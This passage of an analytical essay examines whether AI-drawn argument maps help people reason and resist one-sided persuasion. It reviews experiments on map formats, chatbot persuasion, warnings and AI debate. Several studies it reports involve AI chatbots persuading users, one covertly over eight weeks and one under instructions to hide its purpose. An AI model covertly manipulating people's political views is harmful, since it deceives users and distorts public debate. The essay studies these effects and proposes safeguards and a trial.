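The strongest reason to hold AI to a higher standard is that many people may use the same model. Among fifty editors in fifty towns, some will lean towards cyclists and others towards drivers, but if every town uses one model, any slight lean it has towards cyclists will appear in every map. Science News raises the same concern about writing assistants, which could shift a whole population's opinion on a policy. Responsibility is also clearer with an editor. Residents can ask a council officer at a public meeting why the ambulances are missing, and Lequeu and colleagues argue that every step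 in a democratic process needs someone who can answer for it.

Humans frame issues too, which is a good argument against banning AI-drawn maps. But it doesn't excuse developers from adding safeguards, especially since software makes some of them easy.

### Comparing the safeguards

Four safeguards come up repeatedly in the design of these tools, and each deals with a different part of the problem.

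| Safeguard | What it catches best | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Users write their own points first | Omissions that the user knows about | Points that neither the user nor the model thought of |
| Links to sources | Invented or distorted boxes | Comments that no box mentions |
| Rival maps from different models | One model's peculiarities | Slants that the models share |
| Editable structure | Wrong links and strengths | Anything the user doesn't think to question |

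Asking users to write first has the best indirect support. In the Amazon experiment, the summary influenced people much less if they had already read the reviews. Writing down three points about Mill Street differs from reading four reviews, but it also gives people something to compare with the AI's version. It takes only a few minutes and looks more promising than a warning label, because warnings did little for users of the writing assistants.

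Musi and colleagues go further, proposing that the AI ask questions instead of giving a finished answer. In their prototype, four characters take turns to ask for the user's reasons, rebut them, suggest alternatives and point out fallacies. They show that several models can play these parts, but have not tested whether users think better afterwards. The exchange may also be tiresome for someone who has only ten minutes before a vote.

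Links to sources are already common. Vink and colleagues' GroundWork lets experts trace each part of an argument to its source document. *Public Perceptions of Public Participation in Local Government* describes a similar tool that lets residents compare any claim in an overview with the original public comments. But links help only if people follow them, and Wang and colleagues cite research in which people who saw an AI summary were less likely to click on search results.

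A link also can't lead to a comment that the map has left out. Software could solve part of this by listing the comments that no box cites, which would be easy to build. If the map cites 260 of the 300 comments about Mill Street, a sceptical resident could skim the other 40 in a few minutes.

Maps from different models might differ only by chance, since Pirozelli and colleagues noticed considerable variation when they ran the same model more than once. They suggest producing several maps and choosing the most coherent. That seems like the wrong criterion for a contested issue, because a map with no awkward objections can be very coherent. It would be better to collect every point that appears on any of the maps and highlight the ones that some maps lack. Few users will want to read five maps, but many would look at a short list of differences. Models trained on similar text may still share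 gaps, which this comparison would miss.

Editing gives users the most control. In the systems that calculate a score, changing an argument's strength has a predictable effect, whereas an objection typed into an ordinary chat may or may not change the answer. But users can misuse this control, often without meaning to. Someone who wants the bike lane could raise its score from 0.55 to 0.75 by lowering the strength of the ambulance objection from 0.7 to 0.3, and the new score would then just reflect their own opinion.

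Accepting or rejecting boxes that an AI suggests also resembles using the biased writing assistants, where people's freedom to refuse suggestions was not enough to protect them from the bias. An editable map is therefore safer when the user writes the first boxes. Labeling each box with its author would help, because it is hard to tell from a finished map how much thinking the person did. Vink and colleagues found that experts could produce similar argument structures even when they divided the work with the AI in very different ways.

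## What happened when AI-drawn maps were tested on people?

Comparing a map with its source text shows whether the model drew it accurately, but not whether it helps readers make better judgements. To test that, Wang and colleagues, who built Graphionale, gave 204 people AI explanations of puzzle answers as either maps or text. Map readers accepted fewer wrong answers than text readers on verbal puzzles, but did worse on visual ones. For both kinds of puzzle, people preferred the format that helped them less.

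### One map, two formats

Wang and colleagues first showed a simple AI-drawn map to ten people, mostly researchers. One complained that they still had to read a lot of text, and another that they had to keep dragging the map around the screen. Graphionale therefore shortens each box to a few words, such as "5am–6am, walking toward, Statue of Liberty", and shows the full sentence when the user hovers over it. Users can also open and close branches.

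For each puzzle, the researchers gave GPT-5.4 an answer and had it build an argument map supporting that answer. The model then turned the map into two explanations, a diagram and a page of text with headings and bullet points. Both contained the same claims. The text already looked somewhat like an outline, so this was a harder test for the diagram than a comparison with plain paragraphs.

The comparison between text and maps doesn't quite isolate the effect of the layout, because text readers saw full sentences immediately, while map readers saw abbreviations and had to hover to see the rest. Any difference between the groups could come from the boxes and lines, the shortened wording or the folding branches.

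In the easy verbal puzzles, people read where someone was at different times of day and worked out when that person could have gone to the park. In the hard ones, they put seven objects in order or tracked them as they changed places. In the visual puzzles, they chose the missing picture in a grid of shapes, as in some IQ tests.

Two coders checked 180 of the AI's maps, 120 arguing for right answers and 60 for wrong ones. After the researchers refined their prompts, only five maps had structural faults, and each of those had too many lines. Of the maps for right answers, 13% had unnecessary steps and 8% described a picture in ways that nobody could reliably verify. Half of the maps for wrong answers drew a false conclusion from sound evidence, 43% contained false or invented evidence, and 17% left out something essential. These three flaws rarely appeared in maps for right answers, so careful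 readers could use them to spot wrong ones.

That is partly because the researchers made the wrong maps by picking a wrong answer at random and having the model defend it. Each puzzle has only one right answer, so an argument for any other answer must contain a mistake. A mistake that a model makes by itself may be harder to spot. A slanted map of the Mill Street debate might leave out an objection without containing any false steps.

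The researchers randomly assigned each person to one format and one type of puzzle, with about 50 people in each of the four groups. Everyone did 15 puzzles, five easy and ten hard. They answered each puzzle on their own, read the explanation, and then gave a final answer. The explanation supported a wrong answer in five of the puzzles, four of them hard. People who got more than 70% of the puzzles right earned a bonus of 20 cents per correct answer, or 70 cents for two of the puzzles where the AI was wrong.

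### Did maps help people catch the AI's mistakes?

The study measured calibrated reliance, which means accepting an AI's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. The table shows how map readers differed from text readers, in percentage points.

| Measure | Verbal puzzles | Visual puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | −14.4 | about +11 |
| Corrected the AI's mistake | +12.7 | −23.3 |
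| Rejected the AI's answer when it was right | about +3 | +18.6 |
| Relied on the AI appropriately overall | about +3 | −16.5 |

The three approximate figures, which are derived from other statistics in the paper, are not statistically significant, but the other figures are. Correcting a mistake is harder than rejecting a wrong answer because it also requires finding the right answer.

Maps helped people on hard verbal puzzles but made no clear difference on easy ones. On the hard puzzles, map readers followed wrong answers 19.9 percentage points less often than text readers and corrected them 18.2 points more often. Each person saw four such puzzles, so the average map reader accepted about 0.8 fewer wrong answers. This is the best evidence so far that an AI-drawn map can help people reason while they are looking at it.

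The overall improvement was much smaller, though. Appropriate reliance rose by about 3 points across all verbal puzzles, and by 5.7 points on hard ones, which narrowly missed statistical significance. One reason may be that map readers also rejected slightly more of the AI's right answers.

That matters because the AI in this study was wrong a third of the time. If the differences in the table held at other error rates, maps would improve overall reliance only when the AI was wrong on more than about one puzzle in six. With an AI that was wrong on one puzzle in twenty, maps would make overall reliance about 2 points worse. The study is too small to tell whether the increase in rejected right answers is due to chance. If it is, maps would help at any error rate.

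The benefit also seems to depend on whether readers enjoy effortful thinking. Among those who do, map readers followed wrong answers to verbal puzzles 19.5 points less often than text readers, but there was no reliable difference among everyone else. Across both types of puzzle, maps also increased the rejection of right answers more in the first group than in the second, so the first group may partly have become more suspicious in general. Dwyer and colleagues saw almost the opposite pattern in their mapping course, where participants who were less keen on effortful thinking improved, so it is too early to say which users a map would suit.

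### Why did maps make visual puzzles harder?

On visual puzzles, maps made reliance worse on both easy and hard questions. Wang and colleagues think this happened because the map describes the shapes in words, so readers have to match each box to part of the picture while also following the argument. Many participants, including about a quarter of those who had read text explanations, wanted the explanation to highlight parts of the picture instead.

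The researchers also suggest that the map gave people a false sense of understanding that replaced real checking. Map readers did spend less time on each visual puzzle, 28 seconds compared with 37. But if maps had simply made people too trusting, they should have accepted more of the AI's right answers as well as its wrong ones, and they rejected far more of the right ones. Confusion seems to explain this better than misplaced trust, although both could have played a part.

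Public debates often involve pictures too. Suppose the Mill Street map includes the claim that the road would still be wide enough for an ambulance. A resident could check this more easily on a street plan with the widths marked than by reading three more boxes about it. These results come from one kind of diagram and one kind of visual puzzle, but they are a good reason not to turn everything into an argument map.

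### What people liked

People rated their experience on seven-point scales. Map readers found the task more demanding than text readers did on both verbal and visual puzzles. On verbal puzzles, map readers were also less satisfied (by 0.76 points), found the explanation less usable (0.72) and felt they had learned less (0.82). On visual puzzles, however, they were more satisfied (by 0.74 points) and more engaged (0.99), and rated the explanation as more helpful (0.68).

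On verbal puzzles, maps may have been less popular because they exposed mistakes. About 23% of map readers in the verbal group linked their confidence in the design to the accuracy of the AI's reasoning, compared with 6% in the visual group. One wrote that after finding an error, "I didn't trust the AI to give me a correct answer". Others disliked the many branches.

A company that shows users two versions of a product and keeps the one they rate more highly would drop maps for the verbal puzzles, where they helped people catch mistakes, and keep them for the visual puzzles, where they did harm.

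Asking users how much they trust the tool would not solve this. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who trusted the AI more were more likely to follow its advice (a correlation of 0.43), and people who trusted it less were more likely to use the evidence. One participant said, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". The study can't show that distrust caused the checking, but it suggests that a tool designed to win trust could discourage people from checking for errors.

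Much of the other research on diagrams of AI reasoning relies on what users say about them. *Interactive Reasoning* (2025) turned a model's reasoning into a tree that users could edit, and every participant valued being able to review the reasoning before seeing the answer. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) evaluated a system that shows a model's reasoning as a graph, partly by interviewing 16 users. These studies can help designers find confusing features, but given Graphionale's results, users' approval is weak evidence that they make better decisions.

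Popularity still matters because a map can't help people who stop using it. Wang and colleagues paid people to finish all 15 puzzles, but a resident reading about Mill Street can give up after one look. Users are also sometimes right about what helps them. The trainee teachers in Barcelona preferred text to DebateGraph and did somewhat better with text.

A developer could measure both by planting mistakes in some explanations during testing, then recording how many users catch them and how many stop using the tool. Nowak and colleagues plan a test with planted errors for Glassbox. Based on Graphionale, it would be sensible to start by showing text by default and offering a map for harder verbal questions.

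### Do richer explanations usually help?

Graphionale's mixed results are typical of research on AI advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured whether people relied on AI appropriately. Explanations and other changes to how people received the advice helped in seven studies, did harm in five and had no clear effect in six.

A richer display can also make people more accurate without helping them spot mistakes. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment in which 240 people judged whether used cars were overpriced. An AI gave a verdict based on photos and technical details, and was right about 75% of the cars. Some people saw only this verdict. Others also saw a written explanation, separate verdicts based on the photos and the details, or both.

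People who saw everything judged 66.9% of the cars correctly, compared with 61.8% for people who saw only the overall verdict. They accepted right advice more often (77.4% vs. 67.8%) but caught fewer of the AI's mistakes (35.4% vs. 43.8%). The drop in mistakes caught could be due to chance, but nothing suggests that the extra information helped people tell right advice from wrong. Either group could have scored 75% by agreeing with the AI every time, so almost anything that made people agree more would have raised their scores.

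Seeing the separate verdicts made people trust the AI more when the verdicts matched. On those cars, people who saw both verdicts caught 25% of the AI's mistakes, while people who did not see them caught 37.5%. Yet Mishra and colleagues had chosen the cars so that the AI was no more accurate when the verdicts matched. When the verdicts conflicted, seeing them made no difference.

This is a warning for map designers because both verdicts came from the same model, and one model may also write every box in favour of a bike lane.

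The map in Graphionale helped people catch mistakes on verbal puzzles, but the extra information about cars did not. The most likely reason is that people could check the map. A reader can compare "walking toward the Statue of Liberty" with the puzzle, whereas being told that a car looks well kept doesn't show whether its price is fair. Mishra and colleagues similarly suggest that transparency helps most when people can use it to confirm or reject an answer.

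The experiments also differed in timing and pay. People in the Graphionale study gave their own answer before seeing the explanation, and could earn extra for correctly solving two puzzles that the AI got wrong. The car buyers saw the AI's advice alongside each car and got a fixed payment. A tool that opens with a finished map is more like the car experiment.

If a map's benefit depends on people being able to check its claims, it should help more with some parts of a public debate than others. A resident can check a box about accidents on Mill Street against the council's records, but can't look up how much extra trade would justify a delayed ambulance.

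What an explanation contains may matter as much as its format. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), people saw a language model's guess at the answer to a two-option question, and some also saw its arguments for both options. Those who saw the arguments moved less towards the guess. Someone who started 50% sure that the guess was right would have ended about 74% sure with the arguments, compared with 83% without them. In an exploratory analysis, people who saw the arguments were also more accurate when the guess was wrong. A developer could offer arguments for both sides in an ordinary chat window.

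When people use the AI may also matter. *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026) found that people with enough time showed less myside bias, the tendency to favour one's own side, if they could use a chatbot late in the task than if they had none. One participant chose a position and wrote an essay before asking the chatbot for pros and cons. Only 15 of the 48 people with late access became less one-sided while using it. Still, the finding fits the idea that people should write down their own points about Mill Street before seeing the AI's map.

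### Groups and classrooms

Judging an AI's answer on one's own is quite different from deliberating with other people. Guided Sensemaking is meant for groups, but Bhatia and colleagues describe only a design and an imagined classroom, and report no experiment.

In their example, a teacher asks whether collaborative documents work better than taking turns editing. A student writes that collaborative documents "can be very confusing", especially large spreadsheets. The first agent asks whether the confusion comes from the collaboration or from the complexity of spreadsheets. The student can't reply to the agent and can only revise the text. The designers hope this will encourage reflection before posting. Meanwhile, the second agent adds a box to the student's personal map. Once the student submits the argument, the third agent adds it to the group's map.

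Even this short example distorts the student's argument. The box reads "Collaborative editing is confusing", which omits the student's "can be" and the point about spreadsheets. Bhatia and colleagues emphasise that all the arguments come from the students, but classmates looking at the map would see a stronger claim than the student made. The designers plan to test learning, bias and performance in larger groups. They should also ask students whether the boxes match what they meant.

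*Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) tested asking people questions before a discussion, which is roughly what the first agent does. Some participants reflected on a policy issue with an AI before discussing it in groups. Their opinions moved by 0.73 points on average over the whole experiment, compared with 0.76 in a "static" version and 0.79 in the control group.

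The paper takes this as a sign that the AI did not steer people. That is only partly reassuring, because an AI could change which way people move without moving them further. Opinions within groups also converged most after the AI-guided reflection, perhaps because people understood each other better or because the AI had already led them to similar thoughts. The experiment didn't involve a map, so it supports the questioning agent more than the two that draw.

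Classroom studies have combined maps with chatbots, but they provide little evidence about what the maps contributed. *Argument-Mapping Using ChatGPT to Enhance the Quality of Scientific Arguments for Students* tested nursing and teaching students before and after they used ChatGPT and argument maps together. Their argumentative writing improved significantly, especially in clarity and structure. The chatbot, the maps or ordinary writing practice could each explain the improvement.

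*Gotcha! Enhancing Argumentation as a Basis for Critical Thinking* (Crudele and Raffaghelli, 2025) made a more useful comparison, because one of its three groups used ChatGPT alone. But only 17 students took part. With about six students per group, a study can reliably detect only a difference of more than one and a half standard deviations, about twice the gain in the best mapping courses.

Separating the two effects requires four groups, which get maps, a chatbot, both or neither. Suppose essay scores rise by these amounts:

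| | No map | Map |
|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | 4 points | 5 points |
| Chatbot | 9 points | 10 points |

A study with only the last group would report a gain of 10 points from "AI-supported argument mapping". The other groups show that 4 of those points would have come without the chatbot or the map, the chatbot added 5 and the map added 1. If the last group had gained 14 points, the map and the chatbot would have worked better together than their separate effects suggest, which would make a much stronger case for AI mapping tools.

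### Politics, long use and reasoning without the tool

The researchers could count mistakes in both Graphionale and the car experiment because the puzzles had known answers and three experts decided which cars were overpriced. Neither involved a contested political question. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that many real decisions involve ambiguity and competing values, which don't break down neatly into steps.

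Researchers have tested AI conversations about politics, but without maps. In *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026), some people defended their own view while an AI argued the other side, and others argued against their own view. Right afterwards, polarisation had fallen about 0.2 standard deviations more in the first group, both in opinions on the issue and in feelings about those who disagreed. Hostile feelings also fell more in the first group than among people who did a similar task without AI, but that difference narrowly missed statistical significance. An experiment could measure the same outcomes after people read an AI-drawn map, and also test whether they could state the other side's case fairly.

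Both experiments were also short, averaging 47 minutes in the Graphionale study and about 17 in the car experiment. With more practice, people might find maps less tiring, as the Italian party members apparently did after their first week, but they might also stop checking them. In the Graphionale study, the AI was wrong so often that people had good reason to stay alert. If it were wrong once in fifty answers, a user might see only correct maps for weeks and stop opening the boxes before the first mistake appeared.

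The two experiments also did not test how well people reasoned without the AI afterward. Graphionale's users rated how much they felt they had learned, but their other ratings show that such impressions can be misleading. The researchers could instead have given everyone new puzzles with no explanation, at the end of the session and again a month later.

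## Would AI-drawn maps help people resist one-sided persuasion?

A chatbot arguing for a bike lane may make no false steps that a careful reader could catch, unlike the AI in the Graphionale study. Researchers have tested chatbot persuasion on tens of thousands of people, though without maps, and the results show the kind of persuasion a map would have to counter.

### How chatbots change minds

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Participants talked with one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them of a position on one of 707 political issues. On a 0–100 scale, the models moved opinions by an average of 9.4 points compared with a control group. The researchers estimate that combining everything that made the models more persuasive would move opinions by 15.9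 points, and by 26.5 among people who initially disagreed.

Support for election candidates is harder to shift than support for a ballot measure. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes an experiment by Lin and colleagues in which more than 2,300 Americans talked with a chatbot that favoured either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Support for the chatbot's candidate rose by 2 to 3 points, more than a typical political advertisement achieves. In a similar experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, the effect was at least 10 points. A local vote on a bike lane is probably closer to the ballot measure, because few people have long-standing loyalty to either side.

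Chatbots can also outdo skilled human persuaders. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the topics and spent about eight hours preparing. In text conversations, the debaters moved people by 8.3 points and the AI by 12.9.

The AI's main advantage seems to be the amount of information it provides. It wrote 294 words per message, compared with the debaters' 54. When the researchers limited it to human speed and length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Likewise, in the 2025 experiments, the most persuasive of eight strategies was supplying plenty of facts and evidence. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point.

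*Just the Facts* (2026) tested this more directly with conversations meant to weaken people's belief in conspiracy theories. Telling the AI to avoid evidence and reasoned counterargument made it much less persuasive. Telling it to be brief halved the length of its messages and cut the number of claims by about a third, to 17.7, but had no clear effect on persuasion. Facts therefore seem to matter a great deal, but extra facts may add little beyond some point.

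These claims are not always true. In the 2025 experiments, 81% of the models' claims were rated as accurate. But for one version of GPT-4o, the figure was 62% when its instructions emphasised information and 78% when they didn't. Falsehood itself doesn't seem to persuade people, because a model told to invent facts was no more persuasive. More likely, a model makes more mistakes when it produces many claims. People rarely notice these mistakes. In the experiments with debaters, the share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated with people's sense that their partner had made things up.

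Most of the AI's persuasive effect fades. About 40% of it remained after a month in the 2025 experiments, and about a third in the election experiment. When Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues contacted people again after five to ten months, the effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This fading offers little protection if the council votes next week.

### Does this happen in ordinary use?

People in these experiments had agreed to discuss politics with a chatbot. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied people who hadn't. They built a general-purpose assistant, which 3,160 people used for everyday tasks. For some users, the assistant quietly argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally.

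After eight weeks, those users' attitudes had shifted by only 0.034 standard deviations, while a single openly persuasive conversation shifted other participants' attitudes by 0.36. The hidden campaign failed largely because it had few chances to discuss basic income. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more chances, 40% of the targeted users never had a conversation that mentioned it.

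This is reassuring about chatbots in general but less so about deliberation tools. Someone who opens a tool to think about Mill Street has already chosen the topic and is ready to read arguments about it. If the tool is slanted, its users are much like the people who had the openly persuasive conversation, except that they may think the tool is neutral.

### What could a map do about it?

Suppose a cycling group's chatbot makes 12 claims in favour of the lane. Three are about accidents, two about cleaner air, and seven about trade, such as higher sales and fewer closures. In a chat, these can feel like 12 separate reasons. A good map would group them into three, and show that all seven claims about trade depend on cyclists stopping at shops more often than drivers do. A resident who doubts that premise can set aside all seven. The map could also mark the claims that have no source, and show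 an empty space where the objections should be.

A map can't show by itself that a claim is false. If the chatbot says that a lane in another town doubled the shops' sales, the figure looks the same in a box whether it is real or invented, so somebody has to check it. Similarly, the resident can see from an empty space that objections are missing, but not that one of them is about ambulances.

Maps may also do little against appeals to act, because a chatbot that simply asks a supporter to sign a petition makes no claim for a map to examine. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), AI models asked people to sign real petitions. In the second study, a conversation raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. Supplying information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing attitudes but the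 worst for getting signatures (16.2 points). Helping people plan how they would act worked better (21.2 points). The effect on behaviour was concentrated among people who already supported the cause.

A simpler way to deal with a flood of claims is to limit the length and speed of the AI's messages. In the experiments with debaters, this reduced the AI's effect by 4.2 points, or about 30%. A campaign wouldn't choose to do this, but a council could require it of any chatbot it hosted.

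### Four conditions for protection

The case for AI-drawn maps as protection against one-sided persuasion rests on four doubtful assumptions: that people open the map, that it contains the other side's best arguments, that readers judge those arguments by their content, and that the mapmaker is independent of the persuader.

People have little reason to open a map unless they suspect an argument is one-sided, and if they do open one, they may not check it for errors. *MeetMap* (2025) tested software that maps online meetings as they happen. When the AI drew the map, users mostly read it and left any editing until after the discussion. Only two users pointed out inaccurate boxes.

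A map with weak objections could be worse than no map. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) describes the psychologist William McGuire's 1961 theory that a weakened version of an argument can prepare people to resist the full version later, much as a vaccine containing a weakened germ prepares the body to resist a disease. A 2010 meta-analysis found that this works in many contexts, and that the resistance extends to arguments the original message didn't mention. Teachers can use this to protect people from manipulation, but persuaders can use it too. If the map's only objection is "some drivers may be slightly delayed", with a confident reply underneath, readers may be quicker to dismiss the ambulance problem when a neighbour raises it.

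It is unclear how much this would matter in practice. In the election experiment, attempts to answer objections in advance were less persuasive than facts. But the experiment measured support for a candidate, not how people responded when someone later put the objection to them properly.

The third assumption conflicts with much of what researchers know about maps and chatbots. Readers of diagrams tend to favour the side with more boxes, and Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues suggest that people may treat the number of claims in a conversation as a sign of a strong case. A map that gave each of the AI's 37 claims its own box would create both problems at once. In Cullen and Sharma's pilot, a one-sided map also seemed to persuade opponents of a border wall more than the same argument in prose.

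It is difficult to keep the mapping tool independent of the chatbot because a few companies supply most of the models. The campaign's chatbot and the council's mapping tool might run on the same model. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues warn that developers could bias public debates by deciding which positions their models will argue for. A developer that did so could affect both the chatbot's argument and the map.

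Even if each assumption is usually true, all four may rarely hold together. Suppose a map halves a 12-point shift when all four hold and does nothing otherwise. If each holds 70% of the time, independently of the others, all four hold 24% of the time. The map would then reduce the shift by about 1.4 points on average, instead of 6.

### Is a warning enough?

Maps should also be compared with a much simpler form of protection, a short written explanation. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) gave some people a few sentences to read before they talked with a persuasive AI. The text explained that people can instruct language models to persuade, and that models may emphasise one side of an issue. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, reading it cut the change in attitudes by 48%. Also telling people which side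 the AI would take made no significant difference.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, found a similar effect among 1,500 British adults. A persuasive chatbot moved people by 12.6 points when it had no label and by 13.1 when a prominent label identified it as AI. The label added little information, since at least 98% of those who saw no label already knew the chatbot was AI. But when the researchers also revealed the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its purpose, the shift fell to 6.3 points.

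Warnings don't always work this well. Participants in the election experiment knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia (2025), and it still changed their views. Warnings also failed to protect users of the biased writing assistants. In *Just the Facts*, telling people that the AI would try to talk them out of a conspiracy theory didn't clearly weaken the AI's effect, though the estimate is uncertain enough that the warning could have halved it.

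One possible explanation is that a warning prompts people to look for weak arguments, and the AI arguing against conspiracy theories had good ones. If so, warnings help people tell good arguments from bad. But warnings might instead make people more stubborn about politics in general, which would also reduce persuasion but wouldn't improve judgement. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) found that a lesson on how language models work reduced persuasion, and argues that protection should involve discernment as well as resistance.

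The resident can learn from a warning to be careful with the cycling group's chatbot, but a map could show them that the premise about cyclists and shops is the one to check. To be worth the extra effort, the map would have to improve people's discernment, so that they reject bad arguments while still accepting good ones.

### One adviser or two opposed advisers?

The closest evidence on whether seeing the other side improves judgement comes from research on debate between AIs. One group hears a single adviser argue for an assigned answer, which may be wrong, while another hears two advisers argue for opposite answers. Because the questions have correct answers, researchers can measure accuracy as well as how much people change their minds.

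In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), 68 people judged claims about COVID-19 in 896 sessions. Half held mainstream views about COVID-19 and half were sceptics. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used claims about little-known developments in science and technology. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), people answered questions about a story they hadn't read, with help from human or AI advisers who had. The table shows how often people chose the right answer after the advice and, where the researchers measured it, before.

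| Experiment | One adviser | Two opposed advisers |
|---|---|---|
| Story, human advisers (2023) | 74% | 84% |
| Story, AI advisers (2023) | 80% | 78% |
| COVID-19 claims (Rahman and colleagues) | 61% before, 60% after | 63% before, 70% after |
| Science and technology (Carro and colleagues) | 51% before, 49% after | 41% before, 58% after |

In three of the four comparisons, people did better with two advisers. The gain in the last row may be partly luck, because the group with two advisers started below 50%, the level expected from guessing. Judging from the percentages, the groups had about 90 and 80 people, too few to show that their final scores of 58% and 49% differ by more than chance.

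The AI advisers in the 2023 experiment made no clear difference, perhaps because they were poor at finding useful quotations and often repeated them. Current models would probably do better. In the COVID-19 experiment, people with mainstream views were 15 points more accurate with two advisers than with one, but for sceptics the difference was under 5 points and not statistically significant.

The second adviser helped mainly by stopping people from abandoning right answers. People with mainstream views switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 23% of sessions with one adviser and 9% of sessions with two.

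Hearing both sides can also make people less accurate when the single adviser is right. Rahman and colleagues' figures imply that people with one adviser reached the right answer 84% of the time when the adviser was right and 37% when the adviser was wrong. With two opposed advisers, accuracy was 70%. At those rates, two advisers are better only if the single adviser would be right less than about 70% of the time. Adding the other side therefore makes sense for a campaign's chatbot, which argues for the lane whatever the facts are. It makes less sense for a reliable reference tool answering a factual question, because the second adviser would usually be defending an error.

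Two experiments by Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues found no benefit from showing people written arguments for both sides. In the first, *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), 194 people had 90 seconds to answer each question about a long passage. Seeing an argument for each of two answers did not make them more accurate, but seeing relevant quotations from the passage did. The researchers suspected the arguments failed because they didn't respond to each other, so they added a round of counterarguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022). This didn't help either.

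These experiments are discouraging for map designers because a pro-and-con map resembles two short written cases side by side. People in Rahman and colleagues' study, by contrast, spent about 11 minutes on each claim, could question both advisers, and saw arguments with citations. A resident with ten minutes before a vote might get more from five well-chosen quotations from traffic studies and the ambulance service than from a map of 30 claims.

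On political questions without a correct answer, hearing both sides seems to at least weaken one-sided persuasion. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), 83 people discussed a topic with a chatbot. When the chatbot always disagreed with them, 59% changed their opinion, compared with 31% when it gave a balanced view. The study can't show which changes were improvements, and someone with a badly mistaken view might benefit from a chatbot that disagrees.

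### Who should draw the map?

The cycling group's chatbot could map its own case for the Mill Street lane. The map might have 12 boxes in favour and one weak objection, with a reply. Every link could be correct, and a resident could trace each box back to the conversation, but the map would omit the ambulances, just as the conversation did. A map like this makes the chatbot's reasoning easier to inspect but does little to protect residents from its omissions.

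A separate model could instead read the conversation, group the 12 claims into three reasons, mark the claims without sources and look for the best case against the lane. It would probably find the cost, the lost parking and the bus delays. It might have to search local documents to find the ambulance problem.

The second model might also accept the first one's claims. When Carro and colleagues used language models as judges, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 84% to 77% after it received advice from a single AI adviser. A mapmaker should therefore look for objections before it reads the persuader's case, and it helps to use several different models. In the same research, discussion improved the accuracy of panels of seven different AI judges from 58% to 64%, but didn't help panels of copies of one model.

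In the third arrangement, the resident starts the map before talking to the chatbot. Someone who lives near the hospital might write, "Ambulances come down this street all day." A separate model could respond with a question about whether a narrower road would slow the ambulances. It could also add objections the resident hasn't thought of and, later, the chatbot's claims.

Some indirect evidence supports this approach. In *MeetMap*, another version of the software had users place AI-written boxes on the map themselves, and 13 of 20 users said this gave them more control. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* found that a bot that added missing arguments increased the number of different arguments people made by 8%, even when it was labeled as AI. The chatbots proposed by Musi and colleagues, which question and rebut the user, would suit this role but have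 not been tested.

The third arrangement looks the most promising, but it requires the most from people. A resident who has just moved to town may have nothing to write about ambulances. Someone certain about the lane may write five boxes in favour and ignore every objection the model adds. Because the model chooses those objections, it can still slant the map. Many people will also skip a step that takes five minutes, whereas anyone can read a warning in 20 seconds.

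### The missing trial

Nobody appears to have published a trial of whether argument maps protect people from AI persuasion. The closest, by Wang and colleagues, used puzzles with known answers. A direct trial would be fairly easy to run, because researchers already have persuasive chatbots and standard ways to measure their effects. They could randomly assign people to seven groups:

1. A conversation about a neutral topic.
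2. A conversation with a persuasive chatbot.
3. The same persuasive conversation after a short warning.
4. The persuasive conversation, then the other side's best case in plain text, with sources.
5. The persuasive conversation, then a map with exactly the same content as that text, drawn by a separate model.
6. The persuasive conversation, then a map drawn by the chatbot itself.
7. A map that people start themselves, then the persuasive conversation, then objections from a separate model.

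The comparison between groups 4 and 5 matters most because they differ only in format. Comparing group 5 with group 3 would show whether the map helps more than a warning, and comparing it with group 6 would show how much the mapmaker's independence matters.

For political questions, the chatbot should argue for the proposal with half of each group and against it with the other half. Researchers can then measure its influence without deciding which opinion is right. Suppose that, without a map, average support for the proposed lane is 62 out of 100 among people who heard the case for it and 38 among people who heard the case against it. The 24-point gap measures the chatbot's influence. If the gap is 10 points among people who also saw a map, their opinions depend much less on which campaign reached them first.

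The gap would also narrow if maps simply made people more stubborn, so the trial needs to test whether people can tell a true case from a false one. Each person could discuss a second topic with a known answer, on which the chatbot argues for the truth half the time. A good map would help people resist the false case without making them reject the true one. The researchers could also ask everyone to write down the strongest argument against their own view, and have graders mark it without knowing which group the writer was in.

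A study would need about 660 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference in persuasion, based on the spread of attitudes in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment. Seven groups would need about 4,600 people, a small fraction of the number in the 2025 experiments. The researchers should contact participants again a month later, since much of the chatbot's effect will have faded by then and the map's may have too.

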